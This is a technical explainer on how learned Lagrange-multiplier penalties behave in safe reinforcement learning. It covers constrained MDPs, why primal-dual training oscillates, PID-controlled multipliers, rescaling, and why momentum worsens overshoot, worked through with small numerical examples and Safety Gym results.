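# Learned safety penalties: how Lagrange multipliers behave in safe reinforcement learning and Safe RLHF

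## Safety limits, costs and learned penalties

Reinforcement learning trains a program, usually a neural network, by trial and error. The program acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, for how well it does, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The program's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm or unsafe behaviour, and a limit on how much cost the designer will accept. Researchers first used this method mostly for simulated robots and later applied it to language models.

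The simplest way to combine the two numbers is to subtract a penalty for cost from the reward, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated robot tasks, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. The designer can instead set an acceptable collision rate and make the fine a Lagrange multiplier, which training raises until the car meets that rate.

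### The constrained problem

The usual formalism is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit d. Write J_R for the total reward a policy can expect and J_C for the total cost. The problem is then to

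maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d.

Both quantities are averages over many runs, so a single run may exceed the limit even when the policy meets it. The violation is J_C − d, which is positive when the policy breaks the limit. In Safety Gym, the cost is 1 for each time step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Ray, Achiam and Amodei add up these costs without discounting in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In episodes of 1,000 steps, a limit of 25 allows an average of 25 steps with unsafe interactions.

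Ray and colleagues argue for stating safety as a limit because, in practice, nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce which level of safety. Experiments support this. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a circle. With a fixed penalty of 1, it collected reward but incurred very high safety costs, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to collect any reward. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) tried to hold the average motor torque of six simulated robots below 25%. A fixed penalty of 0.1 brought torque down to 13.6% on one walking robot but left it at 32.8% on a swimming robot. With their learned penalty, torque ended between 24% and 26.7% on five of the six robots, close to the limit but not always under it, and at 15.2% on the sixth.

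A variant of the fixed penalty applies only to cost above the limit, so it vanishes once the policy complies. The size of the coefficient is still a problem. *CSPO* (2026) explains that a smooth penalty of this kind, such as the square of the violation, generally reproduces the constrained problem exactly only as its coefficient goes to infinity, and that large coefficients make the training signal noisier and can make the policy too cautious.

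### The Lagrangian and its update

The Lagrangian folds the limit into a single objective:

J_R − λ(J_C − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Here λ is the multiplier. While λ stays the same, λd is a constant and makes no difference to which policy is best, so the policy faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each step pays the reward minus λ times the cost. Any standard algorithm can work on that. What makes the method adaptive is a second update, which OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a widely used software library, gives as

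new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is a small learning rate. Training alternates between the two updates, a scheme known as primal-dual training.

Take a limit of 25, a learning rate of 0.01 and a starting multiplier of 0.20, and suppose that the policy improves a little between updates:

1. The policy's cost is 45. The violation is 20, so λ rises by 0.20 to 0.40.
2. The cost has fallen to 35. The violation is 10, so λ rises again, to 0.50.
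3. The cost has fallen to 15. The violation is −10, so λ drops back to 0.40.

The first update, which raises λ from 0.20 to 0.40, changes how training treats a shortcut that earns 1 extra unit of reward and adds 4 unsafe steps. The shortcut's net value falls from 1 − 0.80 = 0.20, which training encourages, to 1 − 1.60 = −0.60, which training discourages. The second update raises the multiplier again although the cost is already falling. This happens because the update depends on the size of the violation and not on whether it is growing or shrinking, which causes the oscillation.

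In practice, J_C is estimated from recent episodes, and convergence proofs such as the one by Tessler and colleagues assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. Practitioners still have to choose the multiplier's starting value and learning rate by hand. According to OmniSafe, the agent may earn little reward if either is too high and may break the limit if they are too low. The method therefore still requires some of the tuning it was meant to eliminate, though in a milder form.

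### The multiplier as a price

If a fixed policy breaks the limit, the Lagrangian falls without bound as λ increases. If the policy keeps the limit, the Lagrangian is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the reward J_R. Finding the policy with the highest worst-case Lagrangian over λ is therefore equivalent to solving the constrained problem. Primal-dual training reverses the order by looking for the best policy at each λ, then for the λ at which that best value is smallest. A solution is a saddle point, meaning a policy and a multiplier such that no change of policy alone raises the Lagrangian and no change of multiplier alone lowers it.

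Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the constrained problem and its best-weighted version have the same optimal value if rewards are bounded and the limit is strictly feasible, meaning that some policy meets it with room to spare. The proof uses the fact that, for any two policies, there is a third whose reward and cost both lie the same chosen fraction of the way between theirs. The equality can fail when a policy must keep its limit under several possible models of the environment at once. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the two values differ, and the gap closes when the models coincide.

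At the saddle point, the multiplier is roughly the extra reward available from raising the cost limit by one unit. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* derive the same idea for a firm with a limited stock of raw material, where the multiplier is the extra profit from one more unit of stock and so the most the firm would pay for it. In safe reinforcement learning, the cost limit takes the place of the stock. If the optimal multiplier at a limit of 25 is 0.40, raising the limit to 26 would increase the best achievable reward by roughly 0.40. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) describes this quantity as the slope of the curve of best achievable reward against cost. Where the curve is steep, a slightly higher limit would allow much more reward. This interpretation applies only to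 the optimal multiplier. Partway through training, the multiplier is closer to a running total of past violations and may be far from its optimal value.

A limit that does not bind has a multiplier of zero, because loosening it would not increase the reward. For example, if the most rewarding policy has a cost of 12 against a limit of 25, each update subtracts 0.13 from the multiplier. A multiplier of 0.40 then falls to 0.27, 0.14, 0.01 and finally 0, where the max in the formula keeps it from going negative. Real training does not always go this smoothly. In experiments by Tessler and colleagues, one walking robot trained with no penalty used 24.6% torque, just inside the limit, and earned a reward of 3,364. With the learned penalty, it ended at 25.2% torque and a reward of 592.

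### Three ways to rank reward and cost

"Safety first" can mean several different things, and a small example separates them. Four policies are available, and the limit is 25.

| Policy | Reward | Cost | Reward minus cost | Ten times reward, minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 20 | 290 |
| C | 40 | 25 | 15 | 375 |
| D | 45 | 50 | −5 | 400 |

Under a strict priority, any reduction in cost outweighs any gain in reward, and reward matters only between policies with equal cost. The best policy is then A. Mathematicians call this ordering lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

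Under a priority up to a limit, cost takes precedence over reward until a policy meets the limit, after which further reductions in cost don't affect its rank. Policies A, B and C all meet the limit, so they tie on cost, and C ranks first because it has the highest reward. If two policies both exceed the limit, the one with the lower cost ranks higher, whatever its reward. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) defines this priority by clipping values before comparing them, so any value better than the threshold counts as equal to it.

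A trade-off lets extra reward offset extra cost at some finite rate. With a fixed penalty of 1, the fourth column gives the scores, and B scores highest. B meets the limit only by chance, because the score doesn't depend on the limit.

Ray and colleagues favour the second ordering because, they argue, safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. Accordingly, when they compare trained agents, they rank every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it. Among the agents that keep it, they compare reward and also the average cost over the whole of training. Strict priority is on paper a special case, with the limit set to the lowest cost that any policy can reach, but no policy can get below such a limit, so it is not strictly feasible.

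A constrained Markov decision process gives safety priority over reward only until the limit is met. For any fixed multiplier λ, the Lagrangian instead trades safety against reward at a constant rate. At λ = 0.40, one more unsafe step improves the training objective if it adds more than 0.40 units of reward, whether or not the policy is over the limit. Primal-dual training tries to enforce the priority through a long series of these trade-offs, adjusting λ as it goes. How well it succeeds depends on whether λ reaches the right value and stays there.

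### Multiplying the rewards by ten

You can test which ordering a system has by multiplying all its rewards by ten and leaving the costs and the limit unchanged. This changes neither the dangers nor the ranking of policies by reward.

In the last column of the table, the fixed penalty is still 1, but the best policy has moved from B to D, which has twice the permitted cost. The same thing happens in OpenAI's self-driving car example when the car's pay rises tenfold. The best policy is still A under strict priority and C under priority up to a limit, because neither ordering trades reward against cost.

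After the change, a learned multiplier is too low to enforce the limit until further updates raise it. Before the change, C is the best policy for any multiplier λ between 0.2 and about 0.67, so training can settle on C with λ at 0.40. Afterwards, C is best only when λ is between 2 and about 6.7, and D is best at 0.40. D exceeds the limit by 25, so with the same learning rate of 0.01, each update adds 0.25 to λ. The policy breaks the limit for seven updates, after which λ reaches 2.15 and C is best again.

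Tessler and colleagues call their method "reward agnostic", meaning that, unlike a fixed penalty, it is invariant to the scale of the reward. This is true of the policy the method eventually reaches, provided no cap keeps the multiplier below the value it needs, but the scale still affects learning along the way. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that scaling the rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged but scales the optimal multiplier with them. They tested the effect in Safety Gym with rewards ten times larger and ten times smaller. The learning curves differed dramatically, and with the larger rewards the multiplier had still not reached its full value by the end of the plotted run. When they rescaled the cost part of each policy update to match the size of the reward part, the curves became nearly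 identical.

This recovery happens only while training continues. Once a developer freezes the policy and deploys it, the multiplier no longer adjusts, and the policy keeps the behaviour that the multiplier's past values produced. If the environment then becomes more dangerous, the cost can rise above the limit and stay there.

When the policy is frozen also matters. If the limit in the table is 20 and the rewards are the original ones, none of the four policies has a cost of exactly 20, so the multiplier hovers around two thirds, the value at which B and C tie. It rises while C is in use and falls twice as fast while B is in use. Training therefore spends about two thirds of its time on C, and the average cost is 20, as intended. But the last iterate, the policy when training stops, is either B or C, and if it is C, the deployed system exceeds the limit permanently.

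Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this is an obstacle even when the two problems have the same optimal value. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third place between them. If the weights on the two regions differ, the best policy never needs to visit the region with the lower weight. If the weights are equal, the right policy is at best tied with many others. They therefore make the multiplier an input to the policy and keep updating it after deployment. They prove that, over the long run, the agent stays within the limits and comes close to the best possible reward. This method requires someone to keep measuring the cost for as long as the system is in use.

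## A two-variable example of why the multiplier oscillates

A learned multiplier can oscillate even when there is no noise and no neural network. Suppose that a policy consists of a single number x, that its reward and its cost both equal x, and that the limit is 1. The best permitted policy is then x = 1. The Lagrangian is x − λ(x − 1), and training moves x in the direction that raises it and λ in the direction that lowers it. With very small steps, the two change at the rates

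x' = 1 − λ and λ' = α(x − 1),

where a prime means a rate of change and α is the speed of the multiplier relative to the policy. Both rates are zero at the solution, x = 1 and λ = 1. From any other starting point, training circles the solution and never reaches it. With α = 1, a start at x = 1.5 and λ = 1 goes like this:

1. The policy is over the limit, so λ rises above 1 and x begins to fall.
2. At time 1.57, x is back at 1, but λ has reached 1.5. The penalty still outweighs the reward, so x keeps falling.
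3. At time 3.14, x is 0.5 and λ is back at 1. The policy is now more cautious than it needs to be, so λ drops below 1 and x begins to rise.
4. At time 4.71, x is at 1 again, but λ is only 0.5, which is too low to hold it there. At time 6.28, x is back at 1.5 and the cycle repeats.

The policy violates the limit for half of every cycle. The multiplier peaks just as x returns to the limit, and the excess penalty pushes x past it.

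### From a circle to a spiral

Real training moves in steps. Suppose x and λ each take steps of size 0.1, using the other variable's old value. Every step follows a tangent to the circle, so it ends slightly outside. By Pythagoras, the distance from the solution grows by a factor of √(1 + 0.1²) = √1.01, about half a percent per step. After 100 steps it has grown by a factor of 1.64, turning a swing of 0.5 into one of 0.82. The floor at λ = 0 eventually stops the growth, but by then x is swinging up to about twice its limit.

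The same thing happens with more variables. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) works through the general bilinear case, in which the objective is linear in either variable when the other is fixed. The matrix that maps one step to the next has eigenvalues 1 ± iασ, where α is the step size and σ measures how strongly a pair of variables interact. The magnitude of these eigenvalues is always greater than 1, so the spiral never turns inwards, however small the step size.

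The order of the updates matters, though. If the update to x uses the new value of λ, the path stays bounded, although it still doesn't settle. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) recommends alternating updates partly for this reason. Alternating requires no more computation, because the multiplier's update needs only the violation, which is already measured during training.

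### Curvature as friction

In the example so far, one more unit of x adds the same reward however large x already is. Suppose instead that the reward levels off, as x − 0.1x², and that α = 0.25. Then x' = 1 − 0.2x − λ, and the solution is x = 1 with λ = 0.8. If u is the violation, x − 1, the two equations combine into one:

u'' + 0.2u' + 0.25u = 0.

Trying solutions of the form e^(rt) gives r² + 0.2r + 0.25 = 0, with roots −0.1 ± 0.49i. The imaginary part produces the oscillation, and the negative real part makes it decay. Half a cycle takes about 6.4 units of time (π/0.49), and each swing is about 53% as large as the one before (e^(−0.64)).

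Training often starts without any penalty. Here that means λ = 0 and x = 5, the value with the highest reward. The turning points of x are then as follows. (Since x is only a number, nothing stops it from going below zero.)

| Time | x | Violation | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 6.4 | −1.11 | −2.11 | 1.22 |
| 12.8 | 2.11 | 1.11 | 0.58 |
| 19.2 | 0.42 | −0.58 | 0.92 |
| 25.7 | 1.31 | 0.31 | 0.74 |

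λ peaks at about 2.2 at time 3.6, between the first two rows, which is almost three times its equilibrium value. Curvature can also prevent the outward spiral. With these numbers, simultaneous steps spiral inwards as long as the step size is below 0.8.

The oscillation disappears only when both roots are real, which requires α to be at most 0.01, 25 times slower than the multiplier in the table. Above 0.01, increasing α makes the swings more frequent but doesn't change how quickly they die away, because the real part of the roots stays at −0.1.

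Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization* (1988), derived the general version, for a state x with any number of components. Let f be the quantity to minimise, which in safe reinforcement learning is minus the reward, and let g be the violation. The state moves at the rate x' = −∇f − λ∇g, where ∇ stands for the slope in each direction, and the multiplier moves at the rate λ' = αg. (The α comes from the restatement by Stooke and colleagues.) Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

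x'' + Ax' + αg∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

This equation also describes a weight on a spring. The last term is the spring force, which pulls the state back towards g = 0 more strongly when the violation is larger. The middle term is friction. Its damping matrix, A, is the combined curvature of the objective and the constraint, which is 0 in the first example and 0.2 in the second.

Platt and Barr's convergence proof tracks the system's energy, which is half the squared speed plus half of αg². This energy falls at the rate x'ᵀAx'. If A is positive definite, meaning there is friction in every direction, and the variables stay bounded, the energy falls to zero and the state comes to rest on the constraint. If A is zero, the energy never changes, which is why the first example circles forever. A also depends on the multiplier, so in directions where the cost curves downward, raising λ reduces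 friction. In neural networks, the cost usually curves upward in some directions and downward in others, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

When Platt and Barr used the method to find short tours through a set of cities, the objective was quadratic and the constraints were piecewise linear, which guarantees friction, and the system settled. When they used it to decode noisy signals, the objective was linear and the oscillations persisted. They damped these oscillations by adding a penalty of (c/2)g² to the objective, and any c between 0.02 and 2.0 worked. The penalty adds friction of c∇g∇gᵀ and doesn't move the solution, because it is zero when g = 0. Proportional control, which changes the multiplier's own update, adds friction of the same form.

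### Why breaches and caution cancel

With or without friction, the multiplier and the violations obey a simple identity. As long as λ stays away from zero, adding up K of its updates, with learning rate η, gives

λ after K updates − λ at the start = η × (sum of the K violations).

In the earlier run with a limit of 25 and η = 0.01, the violations were 20, 10 and −10. They sum to 20, so the multiplier rose by 0.01 × 20 = 0.20. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe the multiplier as a memory because it adds up past violations in this way.

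Dividing both sides by ηK gives the average violation. If λ stays bounded, so does the left side before the division, and the average violation shrinks towards zero as K grows. For example, if λ starts at 0 and is still below 2 after 10,000 updates with η = 0.01, the average violation is less than 2/(0.01 × 10,000) = 0.02.

This bounds only the average. In the earlier example where training switched between policies B and C, B's low cost offset C's breaches.

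The floor at zero limits this credit, because once λ reaches zero, further caution can't offset later breaches. The identity then becomes an inequality, so η times the summed violations is at most the change in λ. A ceiling has the opposite effect, because further breaches can't raise λ once it reaches the ceiling. *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (2022) keeps the multiplier within a fixed range to obtain its bounds, and requires the top of that range to be above the optimal multiplier. In the first example, where the optimal multiplier is 1, a ceiling of 0.5 would let x grow without limit.

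### The average policy and the last policy

When the outward spiral starts from x = 1.5 and λ = 1 and runs for 126 steps of 0.1, the average of x is 1.00, as the limit requires, but the last value is 1.94. If training had stopped at step 100, the last value would have been 0.30. A proof that the average converges doesn't rule out either of these last values.

Most guarantees for primal-dual training are of this kind and apply to a mixture policy, which picks one of the policies from training at random each time it runs. In *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that this requires storing every policy from training, and that any one of them may break the limit badly. Practitioners therefore deploy the last policy and give up the guarantee. Li and colleagues make the same complaint about language models, where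 the released model is normally the last iterate.

In the two-variable example, a developer could average the values of x, because reward and cost are both proportional to x. But averaging the weights of many neural networks doesn't in general produce a network that behaves like the mixture of their policies. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that it is hard to represent the average policy without storing all the parameters.

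Average convergence doesn't rule out last-iterate convergence either. The second example above converges, although its objective curves in the policy and is linear in the multiplier. Li and colleagues argue from the bilinear example that standard methods may fail on objectives of this form. The convergence proofs they cite require curvature in both variables, but the lack of a proof is weaker evidence of failure than an observed oscillation. The stronger reason to doubt convergence is that the objective may not curve in a neural network's parameters, even when it curves over the set of all possible policies.

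Researchers who want guarantees for the last policy mostly damp the oscillation. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this by rewarding the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions, which gives the objective curvature, and by shrinking the multiplier slightly at every update. On a problem with one state and two actions, a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating, while their method brought both the violation and the shortfall in reward to zero.

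In the first example, shrinking the multiplier so that λ' = (x − 1) − 0.1λ turns the circle into an inward spiral, but the spiral settles at x = 1.1, 10% over the limit. Shrinking it less reduces this error but also damps the oscillation more slowly. The proven rates reflect how hard it is to get both a small error and fast damping. When the policy is solved almost to completion before each multiplier update, halving the permitted error multiplies the bound on the number of policy updates by about 4. When the two variables move together, the same halving multiplies the bound by about 11. These results cover policies stored as tables and a simple class called log-linear policies, but not deep networks.

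The augmented Lagrangian in the other paper by Lu and colleagues is close to Platt and Barr's squared penalty. On a small grid world, the augmented Lagrangian method converged smoothly while the primal-dual method oscillated. On simulated robots, where the proofs don't apply, it performed about as well as established methods. Optimistic updates, which correct each step with a prediction of the next, also damp the rotation.

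### Slowing the multiplier down

The older remedy is to update the multiplier much more slowly than the policy. Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, analysed such a scheme using the theory of noisy updates that run at different speeds and the envelope theorem from economics.

A slow multiplier gives the policy time to become nearly optimal for the current λ before λ changes noticeably. Let D(λ) be the best value of the Lagrangian at a given λ. By the envelope theorem, the slope of D is minus the violation of the best policy at that λ, with no extra term for how the policy changes with λ. The usual multiplier update therefore moves downhill on D. Since D is a maximum of straight lines, it is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. In the second example, the best x for a given λ is 5(1 − λ), so the violation is 4 − 5λ. Because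 x closely follows this best value, a slow multiplier climbs steadily to λ = 0.8, where the violation is zero, instead of oscillating.

Tessler and colleagues prove that training converges with probability one to a fixed point if the step sizes meet three conditions and some standard assumptions about stability and noise hold. First, the step sizes for the multiplier and for the policy must each add up to infinity, so that training can reach a solution however far away it starts. Second, their squares must have a finite sum, so that noise averages out. Third, the ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's must tend to zero. Step sizes of 1/k for the multiplier and 1/k^0.6 for the policy satisfy all three, and by update 10,000 the multiplier's step size is about 40 times smaller than the policy's.

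The fixed point is only a local optimum, and the proof that it meets the limit assumes that every local minimum of the cost also meets it. The paper argues that this assumption is plausible for a limit on motor torque if gradient descent can always reach a policy that applies no torque. The guarantee fails if a policy can get stuck in a region that is unsafe but locally the safest available.

The accounting identity implies that the violations must add up to 0.8/α for λ to climb from 0 to 0.8, so making the multiplier ten times slower requires ten times as much violation. The following figures are for the second example, starting from x = 5 and λ = 0. The total breach counts only the time above the limit and subtracts nothing for time below it.

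| α | Oscillates | Total breach | Time until x stays below 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | yes | 15 | 28 |
| 0.01 | no | 80 | 56 |
| 0.001 | no | 800 | 724 |

The two slower multipliers remove the oscillation, but their runs approach the limit from above and stay above it throughout. If breaches during training do real damage, the oscillating run is the safest of the three. Stooke and colleagues make the same criticism of the convergence proofs, which allow many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. *Constrained Policy Optimization* likewise notes that primal-dual training guarantees compliance only at convergence.

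*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) proves a bound with the same trade-off. The maximum number of multiplier updates needed is proportional to the squared distance between the starting and optimal multipliers, divided by the multiplier's step size. A smaller step size leaves a smaller final error but takes more updates. In the paper's experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a goal while avoiding five obstacles, with a required safety level of 0.999 for each. Average safety reached that level for all five only after about 10,000 of the 40,000 training iterations, and the final policy was safer than required.

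Practical runs often separate the speeds much less than the theory requires. Paternain and colleagues say that the policy's step size should be far larger than the multiplier's, but in this experiment the policy's was 0.1 and the multiplier's was 0.05. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the two gradients have different scales, which also shift during training. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car with the multiplier held fixed. The better learning rate for the policy was 0.0006 when the multiplier was 1 and 0.0003 when it was 5. They therefore lower the policy's learning rate as the multiplier grows. Their bound on the multiplier's error includes the average amount by which each policy update falls short of the optimum, so the guarantee weakens when the policy lags behind the multiplier.

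Calvo-Fullana and colleagues recorded such a lag in the task where an agent must divide its time between regions. The multiplier's step size was a tenth of the policy's, and the run lasted 400,000 short episodes. At around episode 382,000, the multiplier for one region passed the value at which the agent should have moved there, but the policy didn't switch until around episode 390,000. The multiplier kept rising during those roughly 8,000 episodes because the agent was still neglecting the region.

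## Overshoot in simulated robots and its treatment as a control problem

The same kind of lag appears when training deep networks. In 2020, Stooke and colleagues used the basic multiplier update to train Doggo, a four-legged Safety Gym robot with 12 joints, to press buttons while avoiding hazards. The cost swung above and below its limit of 200 per episode throughout training, and the multiplier oscillated a quarter of a cycle behind it. Most of the Safety Gym tasks produced either similar oscillations or an overshoot that settled slowly.

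The pattern is familiar from control engineering. A controller measures a quantity, compares it with a target and adjusts an input to close the gap, as a car's cruise control adjusts the throttle to hold a set speed. In safe reinforcement learning, the quantity is the policy's cost, the target is the cost limit and the input is the multiplier. An integral controller sets its input in proportion to the sum of past errors. The basic multiplier update is an integral controller because it adds up past violations.

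When the cost oscillates regularly, an integral controller's output lags it by a quarter of a cycle (90 degrees). The two-variable example had the same lag, with λ peaking just as the policy returned to the limit. Changing the multiplier's learning rate makes the swings in λ larger or smaller, but λ still peaks a quarter of a cycle late. A term proportional to the current violation peaks at the same time as the cost, so adding one makes λ peak earlier.

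### The PID update

Stooke and colleagues added this proportional term and a derivative term, which depends on how fast the cost is changing. Engineers call the combination PID control, for proportional, integral and derivative. It is one of the most common methods in their field, but textbooks on Lagrangian methods described updating the multiplier from the violation alone.

The algorithm has three gains, K_P, K_I and K_D, which set the strength of the three terms. A running total I and the previous cost both start at zero. Each update then has five steps:

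1. Measure the policy's cost J_C and compute the violation, Δ = J_C − d.
2. Compute the rise in cost since the last update, ∂ = max(0, J_C − previous J_C).
3. Add the violation to the running total, I = max(0, I + Δ).
4. Set the multiplier, λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).
5. Store J_C as the previous cost and train the policy with the new λ.

Setting K_P and K_D to zero reduces this to the basic update. The integral term is still necessary because the violation is zero at the limit, so the proportional term vanishes and only the running total can supply the steady penalty that holds the policy there.

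The table applies the algorithm to the earlier run with a limit of 25, K_I = 0.01 and a starting multiplier of 0.20, so the running total starts at 20. It adds a fourth update in which the cost rises again, and assumes that the cost wasn't rising before the first update.

| Cost | Violation | λ, integral only | λ with K_P = 0.02 | λ with K_P = 0.02 and K_D = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
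| 35 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 15 | −10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 22 | −3 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.66 |

In the second row, the basic update raises λ although the cost is falling. With the proportional term, λ starts high and falls from 0.80 to 0.70 while the policy is still over the limit. In the last row, the derivative term more than doubles the multiplier because the cost has jumped by 7, even though 22 is within the limit. It never lowers the multiplier when the cost falls, because step 2 discards decreases. (The costs are the same in every column to make the comparison simple. In real training, a different λ would lead to different costs.)

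### A gain of 0.8 in the two-variable example

The two-variable example with curvature shows how much damping the proportional term adds. There the multiplier changed at the rate 0.25u, where u is the violation. With a proportional term, it changes at the rate 0.25u + K_P u', and the equation for the violation becomes

u'' + (0.2 + K_P)u' + 0.25u = 0.

The proportional gain K_P adds to the friction. The roots of r² + (0.2 + K_P)r + 0.25 = 0 are real once 0.2 + K_P reaches 1, so 0.8 is the smallest gain that removes the oscillation. Both roots are then −0.5, which gives a decay rate of 0.5, compared with 0.1 without the proportional term.

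Suppose x starts at 5 again and the running total at zero. The proportional term immediately sets λ to 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. x reaches the limit at time 3.3, dips to 0.83 and then approaches the limit from below without crossing it again. The total breach is 4.1, compared with 15 without the proportional term, and x stays below 1.1 from time 3 instead of time 28. Slowing the multiplier down also removed the oscillation but raised the total breach to 80.

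The derivative term has a different effect. Used alone in this example, and responding to falls as well as rises, it changes the equation to

(1 + K_D)u'' + 0.2u' + 0.25u = 0,

which describes a heavier weight on the same spring. With K_D = 1, the swings die away half as fast. Stooke and colleagues likewise found that derivative control can anticipate violations but may be prone to instability. They left a rigorous analysis of the combined terms to later work.

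### Results in Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues built the controller into proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Cost estimates from a batch of episodes are noisy, so they smoothed the proportional and derivative terms and calculated the derivative term by comparing the current cost with the cost 15 updates earlier. They chose the gains by hand.

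The experiments on the button task, DoggoButton1, used an integral gain of 0.01 and limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. The basic update oscillated, and adding a proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillations at all four limits while the reward stayed high.

In DoggoGoal2, the robot has to walk to a series of goals through a denser field of hazards. The researchers set the cost limit to 50 and varied the integral gain over several orders of magnitude. Higher gains made the swings in cost shorter and smaller until they disappeared. In the two-variable example, a faster multiplier only made the swings more frequent. One likely reason for the difference is that the example starts far above the limit, while an untrained robot often starts below it, so a fast multiplier can take effect before the cost has climbed far.

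The highest integral gains also reduced the reward. A proportional gain of 0.25 or 1 gave a better compromise. Most of the oscillation shrank to the level of the noise once the integral gain exceeded 0.0001, and the reward stayed fairly high while that gain was below 0.1.

To compare settings, the researchers added up the violations over all of training, counting updates below the limit as zero. Those updates therefore couldn't offset violations at other times, although they do in the multiplier's running total. The researchers averaged four runs per setting on four tasks, using a simple point robot, a car and Doggo. On all four tasks, proportional control lowered the summed violations for integral gains below 0.1. On DoggoGoal2, it also reached combinations of high reward and low summed violation that the basic update didn't reach at any integral gain.

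A run on DoggoButton1 with an integral gain of 0.1 suggests why a fast multiplier lowers reward. The run kept the average cost under control, but over the first 500 updates the weight on cost swung between extremes at which training almost ignored either reward or cost. As a result, many updates did nothing to improve performance on the task. With an integral gain of 0.001 and a proportional term, the weight held fairly steady, so the robot could learn from reward at every update.

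The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on DoggoButton1 and slowed the cost's approach to the limit. In two further tests, the researchers raised the limit 5 million steps into training, from 10 to 35 for the point robot and from 50 to 100 for the car. With derivative control, the cost climbed towards the new limit more gradually and overshot it less. A slow approach helps when someone is monitoring a system and may need to intervene.

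### Rescaling the policy's updates

Large multipliers cause another problem, because the cost part of each policy update grows in proportion to λ. At λ = 9 it is nine times as large as at λ = 1, and the policy may change so much in one step that learning becomes unstable. Stooke and colleagues therefore divided the whole objective by 1 + λ:

(J_R − λJ_C)/(1 + λ).

Dividing the objective by 1 + λ makes the weights on reward and cost add up to 1, so at λ = 9 they are 0.1 and 0.9. Because 1 + λ is positive, the division doesn't change which policy is best for a given λ. These experiments also used the rescaling with the basic update, so the rescaling doesn't explain the advantage of PID control.

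The rescaling also gives very large multipliers nearly the same effect. If λ falls from 99 to 49, the weight on cost drops only from 0.99 to 0.98. After a long breach, the multiplier may therefore have to fall a lot before reward has much influence on the policy again.

Gradient balancing deals with the units of reward and cost. It multiplies the cost part of the policy update by

β = (size of the reward gradient)/(size of the cost gradient),

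so that λ = 1 gives the two parts equal influence. When a policy settles at its limit, the two parts must cancel, and since they're now the same size, this happens at λ = 1. The multiplier then no longer measures the price of cost in units of reward. That price is βλ, and most of the information is in β. If all the rewards are multiplied by ten, β grows tenfold at once, whereas λ would have taken many updates to do so.

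This balancing made the learning curves nearly identical in the earlier test with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10. The test used the point robot, a limit of 25, an integral gain of 0.001 and a proportional gain of 0.1. Without balancing, making the rewards ten times larger had the same effect as dividing the controller's gains by ten. In a companion test with integral control only, gains of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 gave the same learning dynamics when paired with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10, respectively.

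### Why momentum does not help

Many training algorithms use momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, so steps grow larger when they keep pointing the same way. Sohrabi and colleagues explained in 2024 why momentum usually makes a multiplier's overshoot worse.

They proved that momentum is a special case of νPI, their own variant of proportional-integral (PI) control, which smooths the violation before using it in the proportional term. (The ν is the amount of smoothing.) For a step size η and a momentum fraction m, the equivalent gains are

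K_I = η/(1 − m) and K_P = −ηm/(1 − m)².

When m is positive, the proportional gain is negative. For example, with η = 0.01 and m = 0.9, K_I is 0.1 and K_P is −0.9. Momentum therefore reduces damping, which a PI controller increases, and keeps raising λ after the cost has started to fall. Nesterov momentum, a popular refinement, never gives a positive proportional gain.

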